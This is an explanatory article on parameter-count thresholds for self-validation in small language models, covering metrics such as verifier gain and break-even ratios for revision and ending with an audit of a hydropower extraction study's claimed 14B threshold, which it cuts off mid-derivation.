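# Parameter-count thresholds for reasoning-based self-validation in small language models

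## What it means for a small model to check its own work

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Small language models have between a few hundred million and about 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a workstation, a laptop or, in some cases, a phone. They make more mistakes than the largest models, so users often add a step in which the model checks its own answer. This is a form of self-validation, which is any procedure in which a model judges or revises its own output without feedback from an outside source such as a calculator, a search engine or a human reviewer.

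Some researchers think a model can check its own work effectively only above a certain size. *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025) covers seven models with freely downloadable ("open") weights and reports a threshold at 14 billion (14B) parameters. Below that size, validation was ineffective, with an F1 score (a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both wrong and missed extractions) under 0.15. At 14B, F1 reached 0.64.

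A claim that self-validation requires a certain number of parameters is easy to act on, because a model's name usually includes its parameter count. The claim is harder to interpret, because parameters can be counted in more than one way and "checking" covers several procedures that have little in common.

### Counting parameters

Most people who care about model size care about memory first. At the usual precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a 12B model needs about 24 GB for its weights alone. Google gives 26.7 GB, including some overhead, for the 12B model in Gemma 4, its current family of open models. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, and at 4 bits the same model needs 6.7 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card. These figures cover only loading the model. Memory use grows with the length of the prompt and the response, so a check that involves pages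 of reasoning needs extra memory.

Quantization leaves the parameter count unchanged but can lower quality. Google offers model versions that simulate low precision during training, and describes their performance as nearly identical to that of the originals. A 14B model may still not check its work equally well at 4 bits and at 16 bits, so a parameter threshold measured at one precision is weak evidence about another.

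The parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of the network into many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 128 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one shared expert. According to Google DeepMind, it has 25.2B parameters in total and uses 3.8B of them for a given token. It runs almost as fast as a 4B model, but it has to keep all its weights in memory. At 16 bits it needs 57.7 GB, not far below the 69.9 GB of the dense 31B model.

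Google DeepMind's 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, is above 14B by total parameters and well below it by active ones. The company's own benchmark scores don't show which count is the better guide. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model scores 88.3%, close to the dense 31B model (89.2%) and far above the 4.5B one (42.5%). On a test of retrieving details from very long texts, it scores 44.1%, about the same as the dense 12B model and 22 points below the 31B. Neither benchmark measures self-checking. A study that places a mixture-of-experts model on one side of a size threshold should at least give both parameter counts.

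People choose small models for offline use and privacy as well as for speed and low memory use. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page describes the two smallest models in the family as able to run completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, point out that local use also reduces the risk of exposing data. For example, a clinic might use a small model because it may not send patient records to an outside service. Having a large hosted model check each answer would give up that privacy. Self-validation appeals to such a clinic largely because it can't use the alternatives.

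### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

Developers can train two models of the same size to do very different things. A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict text from a very large body of it. It continues the text it is given and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends the base version of its 9B model for fine-tuning and research, "not direct interaction". An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. Most self-validation methods assume this further training, since they involve asking the model to judge something.

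Reasoning-trained models have also learned to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A long chain of thought from such a model is often called a reasoning trace. Developers teach this through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, or distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used distillation to transfer reasoning from its 671B-parameter model R1 to models with 1.5B to 70B parameters.

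Users used to elicit chain of thought by telling the model to work step by step or by including a few worked examples in the prompt. This seems to matter much less with recent small models. Srivastava and colleagues tried five prompting styles on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, and found that simply asking the question worked as well as the elaborate prompts or better. They suggest that newer training methods already teach models to work step by step.

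Many current models let the user switch reasoning on and off. Qwen's 27B model from August 2026 writes a block of "thinking" before each answer by default, and the user can disable it or choose among three levels of effort. The same weights can therefore behave like two or more different models in a test.

### One problem, four kinds of checking

In a made-up problem, a teacher needs 40 pens from a shop that sells them only in packs of 12, at $9 a pack. She must buy four packs, for $36. An easy mistake is to divide 40 by 12, get 3.33 packs, multiply by $9 and answer $30.

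In the simplest check, the model gets the problem and its $30 answer back and judges whether the answer is correct. It may reply with yes or no, or with a confidence score such as 80%. Some methods instead read the confidence from the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". This is an accept-or-reject check because it never changes the answer. If the model rejects the answer, a person has to review it, a larger model has to try the problem, or the user gets no answer. The check can fail by accepting the wrong $30 answer or rejecting a correct $36 one.

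Selection needs several attempts at the problem. Suppose the model solves it five times, with some randomness in the wording, and gets $36, $30, $36, $36 and $30. A majority vote returns $36. Alternatively, the model scores each attempt and the one with the highest score is returned. Voting involves no judgement by the model, so it is a borderline case of self-validation, but it is included here because it takes less compute than the model's own scoring, which therefore has to beat it. Voting works when correct attempts agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. A slip as natural as this one could easily appear in three of the five attempts, and the vote would then return $30. No method of selection can return an answer that none of the attempts contained.

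In critique followed by revision, the model comments on its answer and then writes a new one. A good critique would be that nobody can buy a third of a pack, and the revision would round up to four packs and $36. But revision can also make a correct answer wrong. If the first answer was $36, a plausible critique might be that the teacher needs 40 pens and is paying for 48, and the revision would then change the total to $30. In one respect this is worse than a mistaken refusal, because the user receives a wrong answer that appears to have passed a check.

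Reasoning-trained models often check their work without being asked. A trace might first reach 3.33 packs and $30, then correct this to four packs and $36 because the shop does not split packs. The user sees only the $36 unless they open the trace. How much the checking contributed is hard to tell because there is no separate first answer to compare with. Switching off reasoning removes both the checking and the rest of the stepwise working, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either.

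One of these procedures can also include another. If a user asks for a yes-or-no verdict with thinking on, the model may solve the whole problem again in its trace before it writes "no". A study that compares verdicts across model sizes without reporting whether thinking was on omits a substantial part of its method.

### Reasoning, recognising errors and repairing them

Claims about self-validation often conflate three abilities: reasoning in steps, recognising one's own errors, and repairing them. Evidence for one is generally not evidence for the others.

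There is now fairly good evidence that small models can reason in steps. Srivastava and colleagues describe an older view that this ability appears only at around 100B parameters. In their own tests of 72 small models, Microsoft's 3.8B Phi-3.5 solved about 85% of GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5's 1.5B model solved 70%. Scores also varied widely between families at the same size, with Qwen2.5's 7B model solving 92% and Mistral's 7B model solving 55%. In Google DeepMind's more recent results on the 2026 AIME, the smallest Gemma 4 model scores 37.5%, while the previous generation's 27B model, without a thinking mode, scores 20.8%. The 100B figure fit the models of its time, but better training has since made it out of date. This is some reason to be cautious about a 14B threshold for self-validation, though it doesn't show that the newer threshold is wrong.

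Recognising errors is a separate skill from solving problems. A model that solves the pen problem nine times out of ten may still approve the $30 on the tenth, because whatever led it to the mistake may also make the mistake look right on a second reading. Srivastava and colleagues therefore test error-finding with separate benchmarks, including MR-Ben, which asks a model to locate and analyse mistakes in reasoning steps. They report that Qwen2.5's 32B model rivals GPT-4-Turbo, a widely used OpenAI model from 2024, in judging intermediate reasoning. This doesn't fully show how well a model can check its own work, because the benchmark supplies the solutions, and a model that finds mistakes in those could still miss its own.

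Recognizing an error and repairing it don't always occur together. A model may correctly reject $30 but have no better answer to offer. It may also reach $36 by starting again, without identifying what was wrong. An improvement after revision therefore doesn't prove that the model found its error, since a plain second attempt might have done as well.

Whether a small model needs to correct its errors as well as recognise them depends on how it is used. Recognising them is enough if a clinic passes every rejected answer to a nurse, but an unattended program that acts on the revised answer needs a model that can do both.

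### The small models available in late 2026

There is no agreed upper limit for "small". Srivastava and colleagues put it at about 30B parameters. On its *Qwen3.8 27B* page, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis calls open models of up to 4B "tiny" and those from 4B to 40B "small".

The table below shows three current model families and is not a full list. The Gemma sizes come from Google DeepMind, and the Qwen sizes up to August come from Qwen's release list. The newest entry is Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model for local use that TechNode reported on 4 December in *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The Trinity sizes come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), which describes Arcee AI's models.

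| Family | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts models (total / active) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 31B | 26B A4B (25.2B / 3.8B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 35B / 3B |
| Qwen3.6 | 27B | 35B / 3B |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | none in this range |
| Qwen4 | none so far | 35B / 3B |
| Arcee Trinity | none in this range | Nano (6B / 1B), Mini (26B / 3B) |

The "E" in the two smallest Gemma names stands for "effective" parameters. E2B has 2.3B effective parameters, or 5.1B including its embedding tables, which the model uses only for quick lookups. E4B has 4.5B, or 8B with the tables. The tables still take up memory, and at 16 bits E2B needs 11.4 GB, more than twice what you would expect from its name.

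None of the models in the table has 14B parameters, the size at which the hydropower study places its threshold. The dense Gemma models jump from 12B to 31B, and the Qwen3.5 models from 9B to 27B. Someone choosing from these families must either use a model roughly twice the threshold size or decide whether a 9B or 12B model is still too small to check its own work, given that it is at least a generation newer than the models behind the 14B claim.

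## Setting the standard a check must meet

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A check that approves every answer is correct 900 times, which makes it 90% accurate, but it is useless because the user still receives all 100 wrong answers. This happens with small models. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model checks its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 approved its own answers to all 300 mathematics questions, so it never tried again.

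Switching to F1 doesn't solve the problem. If right answers are the positive class, a check that approves everything in this example scores 0.95.

### Precision, coverage and verifier gain

A study should report a check's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it approves, separately from its false rejection rate, the share of right answers it rejects. Reporting both makes it obvious when a check approves everything, because its false rejection rate is 0% but its false acceptance rate is 100%.

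Someone who uses the check mostly wants to know whether the answers it accepts are right. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and coverage is the share of all answers that the check accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the model's accuracy on all its answers.

In a made-up example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right. Its check accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

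| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 540 | 240 | 780 |
| Rejected | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 780 accepted answers, 540 are right, so precision is 69.2%. Verifier gain is 9.2 points at 78% coverage. If a clinic sent every rejected answer to a nurse, the nurse would review 220 answers and find 160 errors, but another 240 errors would go out unreviewed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the work of a review.

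This check gives the correct verdict on 700 answers, so it is 70% accurate. A much stricter check that accepted 60% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones would also give 700 correct verdicts, but its precision would be 85.7% and its coverage 42%. It would accept 60 wrong answers instead of 240.

A verifier gain above zero is easy to achieve. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *A* the share of right answers that the check accepts and *W* the false acceptance rate, then

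precision = a·A / (a·A + (1 − a)·W)

This is larger than *a* whenever *A* is larger than *W*. So a check has a positive gain if it accepts right answers even slightly more often than wrong ones, and a study that reports only that the gain is positive shows very little. The size of the gain matters, and so does coverage, because a system can often raise precision by accepting only its highest-confidence answers.

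Gain also depends on the model's initial accuracy, since it can't exceed the model's error rate. If the check in the table kept its two error rates but was applied to a model that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be only 3.1 points. This complicates comparisons across sizes, because larger models usually start with higher accuracy. They could be better at spotting their errors and still show a smaller gain.

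The measure is based on a system that discards rejected answers and keeps trying until the check accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the check's precision. Lu and colleagues tested the idea on 144 pairings of an answering model and a checking model, with at most ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better at ten attempts than at three. The argument assumes the model has some chance of getting each question right. If it always gets a question wrong, more attempts only give the check more chances to accept a wrong answer.

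In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) report results on two benchmarks, where the one with the larger gain had the lower coverage. Their system rewrites an answer as a series of steps, has a language model judge each step, and then either certifies the answer or declines to. In the main configuration, Qwen3's 14B model solved the problems and judged the steps, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did the rewriting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 56.3% without the check and precision was 87.6% with it, a gain of 31.3 points, but coverage was only 35%. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was already 96.7% without the check. The gain was 1.8 points, and coverage was 87%.

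Low coverage can result from execution errors as well as rejected answers. On the 2025 AIME, the same system certified 19 of 90 attempts and recorded two refusals. The other 69 attempts ended in execution errors, mostly because the program stalled. Counting those errors as rejections would greatly overstate how often the check rejected an answer.

Precision in these tests also means only that the answer matches the key. Outside language models that examined the certified GPQA solutions without seeing the key accepted between 61% and 68% of them. Some of the right answers probably rest on faulty reasoning, although the outside models may also have made mistakes.

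### The break-even point for revision

Revision needs a different standard because it can make right answers wrong. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) therefore separates it from accept-or-reject checks and measures how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it corrupts.

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first. A revision procedure may reconsider only some answers, such as those in which the model has low confidence. Let *T* be the share of wrong answers it reconsiders and *F* the share of right answers it reconsiders. Among the reconsidered answers, the repair rate *r* is the share of wrong ones that end up right, and the damage rate *d* is the share of right ones that end up wrong.

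At first, a share 1 − a of all answers is wrong. The procedure reconsiders a share *T* of those and repairs a share *r* of what it reconsiders, which adds (1 − a)·T·r to accuracy. By the same reasoning, it loses a·F·d by spoiling right answers. The result is an identity that Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use to study revision based on confidence:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)·T·r − a·F·d

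Revision helps if the first term is larger than the second. Dividing both by F·(1 − a)·r gives the break-even condition:

T/F > a·d / ((1 − a)·r)

The left side is how selective the procedure is, and the right side is how selective it needs to be. A ratio of 1 on the left means the procedure reconsiders right and wrong answers equally often, which it could do by choosing at random.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and has a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 90%. A damage rate that high is plausible if the model changes every answer it reconsiders, because changing a right answer to an open-ended question will probably make it wrong. The ratio needed is 0.70 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.40), or 5.25. Chen and colleagues give 2.10, which is the result without the repair rate. Another of their examples follows the formula correctly, so this looks like a slip.

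The slip would matter to anyone who relied on the number. Suppose the procedure reconsiders 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, a ratio of 5, which is well above 2.10. Out of 1,000 answers, it reconsiders 150 of the 300 wrong ones and repairs 60, but it also reconsiders 70 of the 700 right ones and spoils 63. Accuracy falls by 0.3 points.

A procedure can beat the break-even ratio by reconsidering almost no answers, but then it improves almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also require a gain of at least one point. In one of their simulated cases, where the break-even ratio was 9.76, a confidence score that ranked a right answer above a wrong one 80% of the time could add at most 0.26 points.

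The same condition also works as a minimum error rate, which may be easier to use. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, derive it for financial questions, where they score each fact that an answer should contain. Revision pays if the share of facts that a draft misses or gets wrong is at least

damage / (recovery + damage)

In tests with three models of 8B to 24B parameters, a generic instruction to verify and revise recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. At those average rates, the instruction corrects more facts than it damages only when a draft gets at least 45% of its facts wrong. Guo and colleagues' method, which restricts when the model may edit and how much, recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, lowering the minimum to about 13%. The recovery and damage rates for both methods cover all drafts, including any left unedited.

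*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) contains the same accounting and warns that a higher *T* does little when *r* is close to zero, as it is for an obscure fact the model never learned.

Many published results don't include enough detail for any of these calculations. Reitich re-examines a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 could have repaired none of its 9 wrong answers and spoiled 8 right ones, or repaired all 9 and spoiled 17, so its repair rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. To measure that rate, a study has to record whether each answer was right before and after the review.

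### How the break-even point moves with difficulty

The break-even ratio includes a/(1 − a), the number of right answers for each wrong one before revision. Reitich points out that this grows quickly, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a procedure that repaired every error would still lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one in 19 right answers.

The next table varies only the made-up model's initial accuracy. The procedure still reconsiders 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, with the same repair and damage rates.

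| Initial accuracy | Ratio needed | Actual ratio | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 | 5 | +5.5 points |
| 70% | 5.25 | 5 | −0.3 points |
| 90% | 20.25 | 5 | −6.1 points |

The model gains on hard questions and loses on easy ones, even though it is equally able to find and repair errors in both. This can distort comparisons between models of different sizes, because a larger model usually starts with higher accuracy on a fixed benchmark and so has to be more selective to break even.

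In practice, the other rates also change from task to task. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models reconsider every answer, so *T* and *F* both equal 1. GLM4's 9B model started with similar accuracy on GSM8K (64.9%) and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (61.1%). On GSM8K it spoiled 12.1% of its right answers and repaired 19.0% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. On BoolQ it spoiled more of its right answers (22.9%) but also repaired more of its wrong ones (45.5%), and accuracy rose by 3.7 points. The answer format may be part of the reason, since changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right.

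The wording of the prompt matters too. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B each GSM8K question again, its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. When the prompt urged the model to look for errors, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to about 69%, as calculated from the rates they report.

Revision doesn't always help on harder questions. Reitich had Qwen2.5 choose between two Llama 3.2 solutions to each GSM8K problem and compared the choice with the first solution. On problems of one to three sentences, the first solution was right 77.7% of the time, and choosing raised accuracy by 2.6 points. On problems of six or more sentences, the first solution was right only 53.7% of the time, which should have made it easier for corrections to offset new errors, but choosing lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Qwen corrected about 4% of the wrong answers on these long problems, compared with 14% on the short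 ones, and replaced 7.5% of the right answers with wrong ones, compared with less than 1%. This result is only suggestive, because one model was judging another's work, the long group had just 134 problems, and Reitich chose this way of grouping them after trying six.

Chen and colleagues' break-even ratio for a single 0.8B model also varies widely between tasks. It is 2.60 on one science benchmark and roughly zero on GSM8K, where revision spoiled almost no correct answers. A minimum size measured on one task may therefore not apply to another, even within the same model family.

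### Baselines a check has to beat

The simplest baseline for a check is no check at all. Verifier gain already measures an accept-or-reject check against this baseline. For revision, the comparison is between accuracy before and after. Chen and colleagues add a stricter baseline for selective revision, in which the system reconsiders the same share of answers but picks them at random. If selecting answers by the model's confidence scores works no better than selecting them at random, the scores aren't contributing anything.

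A model's own answer probabilities can provide a confidence score with almost no extra computation. To answer a multiple-choice question, a system can compute the probability the model assigns to each option and choose the highest. That probability is the confidence score, and the system rejects answers with low scores. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared two such scores with a true-or-false self-check. LL-SUM adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, and LL-AVG divides that sum by the number of tokens so that long options aren't at a disadvantage.

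The table shows the share of accepted answers that were wrong for the 7B Qwen2.5 model. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark and coverage | LL-AVG | LL-SUM | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 80% | 36.9% | 23.5% | 27.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, 50% | 36.2% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| TruthfulQA, 80% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 39.5% |
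| TruthfulQA, 50% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 35.1% |

The self-check beats LL-AVG in every row, by a wide margin on ARC-Challenge, but beats LL-SUM in only one. Comparing it only with LL-AVG, the weaker baseline, would have led to a much more favourable conclusion. However, LL-SUM sometimes selects a different answer, so part of its advantage may come from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates. Answer probabilities are also harder to use for free-form answers, where the same answer can be worded in many ways.

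The toughest baseline is probably to use the same number of tokens for more attempts. Checking makes a model write more text, which tends to raise accuracy by itself. For example, three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, take seven calls to the model instead of one. Mirzaei argues that the fair comparison is a majority vote over independent attempts that use the same total number of tokens. The study counts every token a method generates, including critiques the user never sees. It uses 16 independent attempts per question to estimate voting accuracy at different token counts, then compares each method with voting at the same count. In 36 comparisons with models of 1.5B to 7B parameters, no method reliably beat voting.

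Voting can also replace an accept-or-reject check if the system accepts only answers that enough attempts agree on. Gupta and colleagues' verifier generated about as much text per problem as eight ordinary attempts. On GPQA, eight attempts with an agreement rule reached 82.9% precision, and the verifier reached 87.6% at the same 35% coverage. Voting alone therefore accounts for about 27 points of the verifier's 31-point gain. With only 100 problems, the remaining difference is too uncertain to interpret, since its 95% interval runs from 8 points in favour of voting to 19 in favour of the verifier.

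The number of attempts that match the verifier's budget depends partly on which tokens we choose to count. The verifier reads much more text than it writes, so counting input tokens as well as output tokens raises the number from eight to 19. Reading a token usually takes less computing time than writing one, so the fair number is probably in between.

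## Auditing the 14-billion-parameter result

Hong-Jun Yoon and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the hydropower study behind the 14B claim in November 2025. They wanted to know which open models could extract facts from the licences that US regulators issue to hydropower projects, and whether a model could improve its results by checking them.

### How the study worked

Yoon and colleagues took two licences from each year between 2014 and 2017 and split them into 209 chunks. For each chunk, a model had to fill in 17 fields, such as the dam's name, its power capacity and the required stream temperature, and leave a field blank if the chunk didn't contain the information. Each chunk is only a small part of a licence, so many fields should have stayed blank, and a model that tends not to leave blanks will invent values.

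The seven models were Qwen at 0.6B, 14B and 32B, Llama at 1B, 3B and 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each model extracted the fields in four ways. In single-step extraction, the model extracts all 17 values at once. In the chain-of-thought version, it first works through six fixed steps, such as identifying the document type and looking for details of power generation. Categorical extraction sorts the fields into six groups. In two-step extraction, the model reports whether each piece of information is present before giving its value.

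For validation, the model received its own single-step output together with the source text and decided which values to keep. This is an accept-or-reject check on each value. Yoon and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions:

- Lenient validation accepts anything that appears in the text or that a reader could reasonably infer from it.
- Moderate validation allows abbreviations and differences in format, but numbers have to match exactly.
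- Stringent validation requires word-for-word support, so even a rounded number is grounds for rejection.

GPT-4o mini, a small hosted OpenAI model, labelled the chunks instead of a human expert, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o mini. Yoon and colleagues call its labels a "bronze standard". GPT-4o mini initially rejected too much to allow a meaningful comparison, so Yoon and colleagues adjusted the procedure until enough values remained. They argue that imperfect labels can still be used to rank models correctly, which is reasonable if the labelling errors affect all the models about equally.

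The researchers ran each combination of model and method once, at temperature 0, so the model always chose the most probable next token. Repeating the runs would probably have changed the results little, but using different licences might have changed them more, because all 209 chunks come from just eight documents.

### The published scores

Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of the reference values that the model found. Suppose the reference labels contain 100 values and a model extracts 200, of which 80 are right. Its precision is 0.40 and its recall is 0.80. F1 combines the two:

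F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.53 in this example. Correctly leaving a field blank does not count toward F1, although inventing a value for that field lowers precision.

The table shows the F1 scores for single-step extraction, the three kinds of validation and chain-of-thought extraction.

| Model | Single-step | Lenient | Moderate | Stringent | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
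| Qwen 0.6B | 0.348 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.397 |
| Llama 1B | 0.318 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.077 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3B | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.633 | 0.640 | 0.532 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.608 | 0.553 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.344 |
| Llama 70B | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.736 | 0.767 | 0.691 |

At first sight, the evidence for a threshold looks strong. After validation, models up to 3B score at most 0.132, while models of 14B or more score at least 0.513. Validation lowers the three small models' F1 by 62% to 81% from their single-step scores, while the stringent version raises Qwen 14B from 0.551 to 0.640. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain capacity before it can judge its own output, and they cite older work that found no reasoning ability in models up to 13B.

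They also propose a mechanism they call "meta-hallucination". A small model tends to produce a plausible value when the text contains none, and the same tendency may lead it to approve that value when it checks. The idea is sensible and fits Mirzaei's test, in which Qwen2.5 1.5B approved all 300 of its own mathematics answers.

A conventional text-processing system, with no large language model, scored 0.549 on the same task, well above the single-step scores of all three small models and level with Qwen 14B's. Llama 3B with validation is a poor practical choice among these systems.

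### The gap between 3B and 14B

The 14B figure is the size of the smallest tested model that could validate its own reasoning, but Yoon and colleagues didn't test any model between 3B and 14B. Their results would look the same if validation began to work at 4B, 8B or 13B, or if it improved gradually over the whole range.

The change could fall outside the range of 3B to 14B, because the models at the two ends of that range come from different families. The Llama results alone place the change between 3B and 70B, and the Qwen results alone place it between 0.6B and 14B. Combining them to get the narrower range assumes that Llama and Qwen models of equal size would check their work equally well.

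GPT-OSS 20B is also hard to place on either side of the threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9B total parameters, of which 3.6B are active for each token. A threshold in active parameters doesn't fit, because the model's active count is close to Llama 3B's size, yet its F1 after validation is between 0.515 and 0.631, while Llama 3B's never exceeds 0.132. By total parameters, the model is well above 14B and should benefit from validation, but its F1 rises by 0.001 with the lenient version and falls with the other two.

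*VerifiedLab* (2026) covers the missing range with ten open models between 3B and 14B, including Qwen3 at 4B, 8B and 14B, Ministral 3 at 3B, 8B and 14B, and Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B. Comparing several sizes within one family makes it possible to look for a threshold without also changing the family. However, these models check values that other models extracted from 100 papers, so the study tests verification in general, not self-validation.

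*VerifiedLab* solves a problem that matters for the Oak Ridge numbers. Software handles cases where the extracted or reference value is blank, so the model judges only pairs where both exist. It also reports acceptance of matching pairs separately from rejection of mismatched ones. This matters because the reference labels mark 4,622 pairs as matches and only 548 as mismatches.

### Each model against its own unvalidated output

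The F1 score after validation depends on both how well a model extracts and how well it checks. Qwen 32B's high score of 0.766 after lenient validation is no improvement on the 0.767 it scored without validation. To measure what the check contributed, we need to compare each model's validated score with its own single-step score.

Only Qwen 14B and Llama 70B clearly improve in this comparison. Qwen 14B gains 0.082 with moderate validation and 0.089 with stringent validation, but loses 0.038 with lenient validation. Llama 70B gains 0.034 with moderate validation and 0.065 with stringent validation. Qwen 32B loses a little with all three, and GPT-OSS 20B loses 0.115 with moderate validation. Two of the four models at or above the supposed threshold therefore do not benefit from self-validation.

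Yoon and colleagues describe the 14B result inconsistently. They write in their discussion that validation improved results only in the 14B model, which overlooks Llama 70B, but in their conclusion that models above 14B reason consistently. If validation helped only at 14B, the result would be a peak at one size, not a threshold.

The results look different again when measured by verifier gain, which here is the change in precision. With stringent validation, Qwen 14B's precision falls by 16 points, from 0.629 to 0.471. This model's success defines the threshold, but according to the published numbers, its check made the surviving values less reliable. With moderate validation, GPT-OSS 20B gains 16 points of precision, but its recall falls from 0.575 to 0.368. Someone who mainly wants to avoid invented values might prefer that result, even though it is a failure by F1.

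The results for chain-of-thought extraction, the study's other reasoning method, are evidence against a threshold. It raised F1 slightly in the three smallest models, by 0.049 for Qwen 0.6B, 0.019 for Llama 3B and 0.001 for Llama 1B. It lowered F1 in all four models with at least 14B parameters. Most of those losses were small, but Qwen 32B's F1 fell from 0.767 to 0.344 because its recall dropped from 0.862 to 0.268.

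Two-step extraction also relies on the model's judgement of what the text contains, and its results are strange. Llama 3B had an F1 of zero and the three largest models scored between 0.041 and 0.051, while Qwen 0.6B and Llama 1B scored 0.262 and 0.277. A 70B model is unlikely to be so much worse than a 1B model at noticing whether a document mentions a dam's name. The cause seems more likely to be a fault in the prompts or in how the software parsed the answers, and such a fault could have affected other results too.

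The settings may also have affected the Qwen scores. The models' sizes match those of the Qwen3 series, which can run with or without thinking. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives separate results for the two modes at 14B and 32B, but Yoon and colleagues don't say which one they used. *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, NVIDIA's page for a model in the same series, says thinking is on by default. It also warns against combining thinking with greedy decoding, the temperature-0 setting that Yoon and colleagues used, because this can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. If they left thinking on, some of the Qwen scores may reflect that combination more than the models' ability, though the results don't prove this.

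A similar question applies to GPT-OSS 20B, which has three levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that the model solves 37.1% of the problems in the 2025 AIME at low effort and 91.7% at high effort. Because effort level can change a single model's score this much, attributing a result to parameter count is risky unless the effort level is known.

### Scores that a filter can't produce

The most serious problem is in the precision and recall figures. Validation in this study can delete values but can't add them, so it can't increase the number of correct ones. Recall on a fixed set of reference labels can therefore only fall or stay the same.

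Qwen 14B's recall rises from 0.490 to 1.000 after stringent validation. If the reference labels contain 1,000 values, the model had found 490 of them before validation, and its precision of 0.629 means that it had extracted 779 values in total. After validation, a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.471 imply 1,000 correct values among 2,123. The number of correct values would have more than doubled and the total nearly tripled, which is impossible for a procedure that only deletes values.

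The same anomaly appears in all 12 validation results for the four smallest models, where recall rises to exactly 1.000 and precision falls. In all nine results for the three larger models, recall falls, as it should. The anomaly therefore affects every model below the supposed threshold and the one model at it.

Yoon and colleagues treat the perfect recall as a sign of meta-hallucination, in which the small models approve almost everything they extracted. But a check that approved everything would leave precision and recall unchanged. The explanation also doesn't fit the small models' rejection rates: with stringent validation, Llama 1B rejected 84.1% of its values and Llama 3B rejected 89.0%.

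With lenient validation, Qwen 0.6B approves nearly everything, rejecting only 1.6% of values, so its precision should hardly change. Of every 1,000 extracted values, 211 are correct before validation, and validation rejects 16. Even if all 16 were correct, 195 of the remaining 984 would still be correct, giving a precision of 0.198, but the published figure is 0.034.

The rejection rates also contradict the headline result. With stringent validation, Qwen 14B rejected 91.2% of its values, so about 69 of the 779 in the example would remain. Even if all 69 were correct, recall would be 0.069 and F1 would be 0.13, below the 0.15 mark under which Yoon and colleagues consider validation ineffective. Either the rejection rate or the F1 of 0.640 must be wrong, unless the rejection rate counts something other than extracted values.

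For the larger models, we can use precision and recall to work out how many values the check must have rejected. The number of right values is proportional to recall, and dividing it by precision gives the total number of values. The share that a check keeps is therefore

share kept = (recall after / precision after) / (recall before / precision before)

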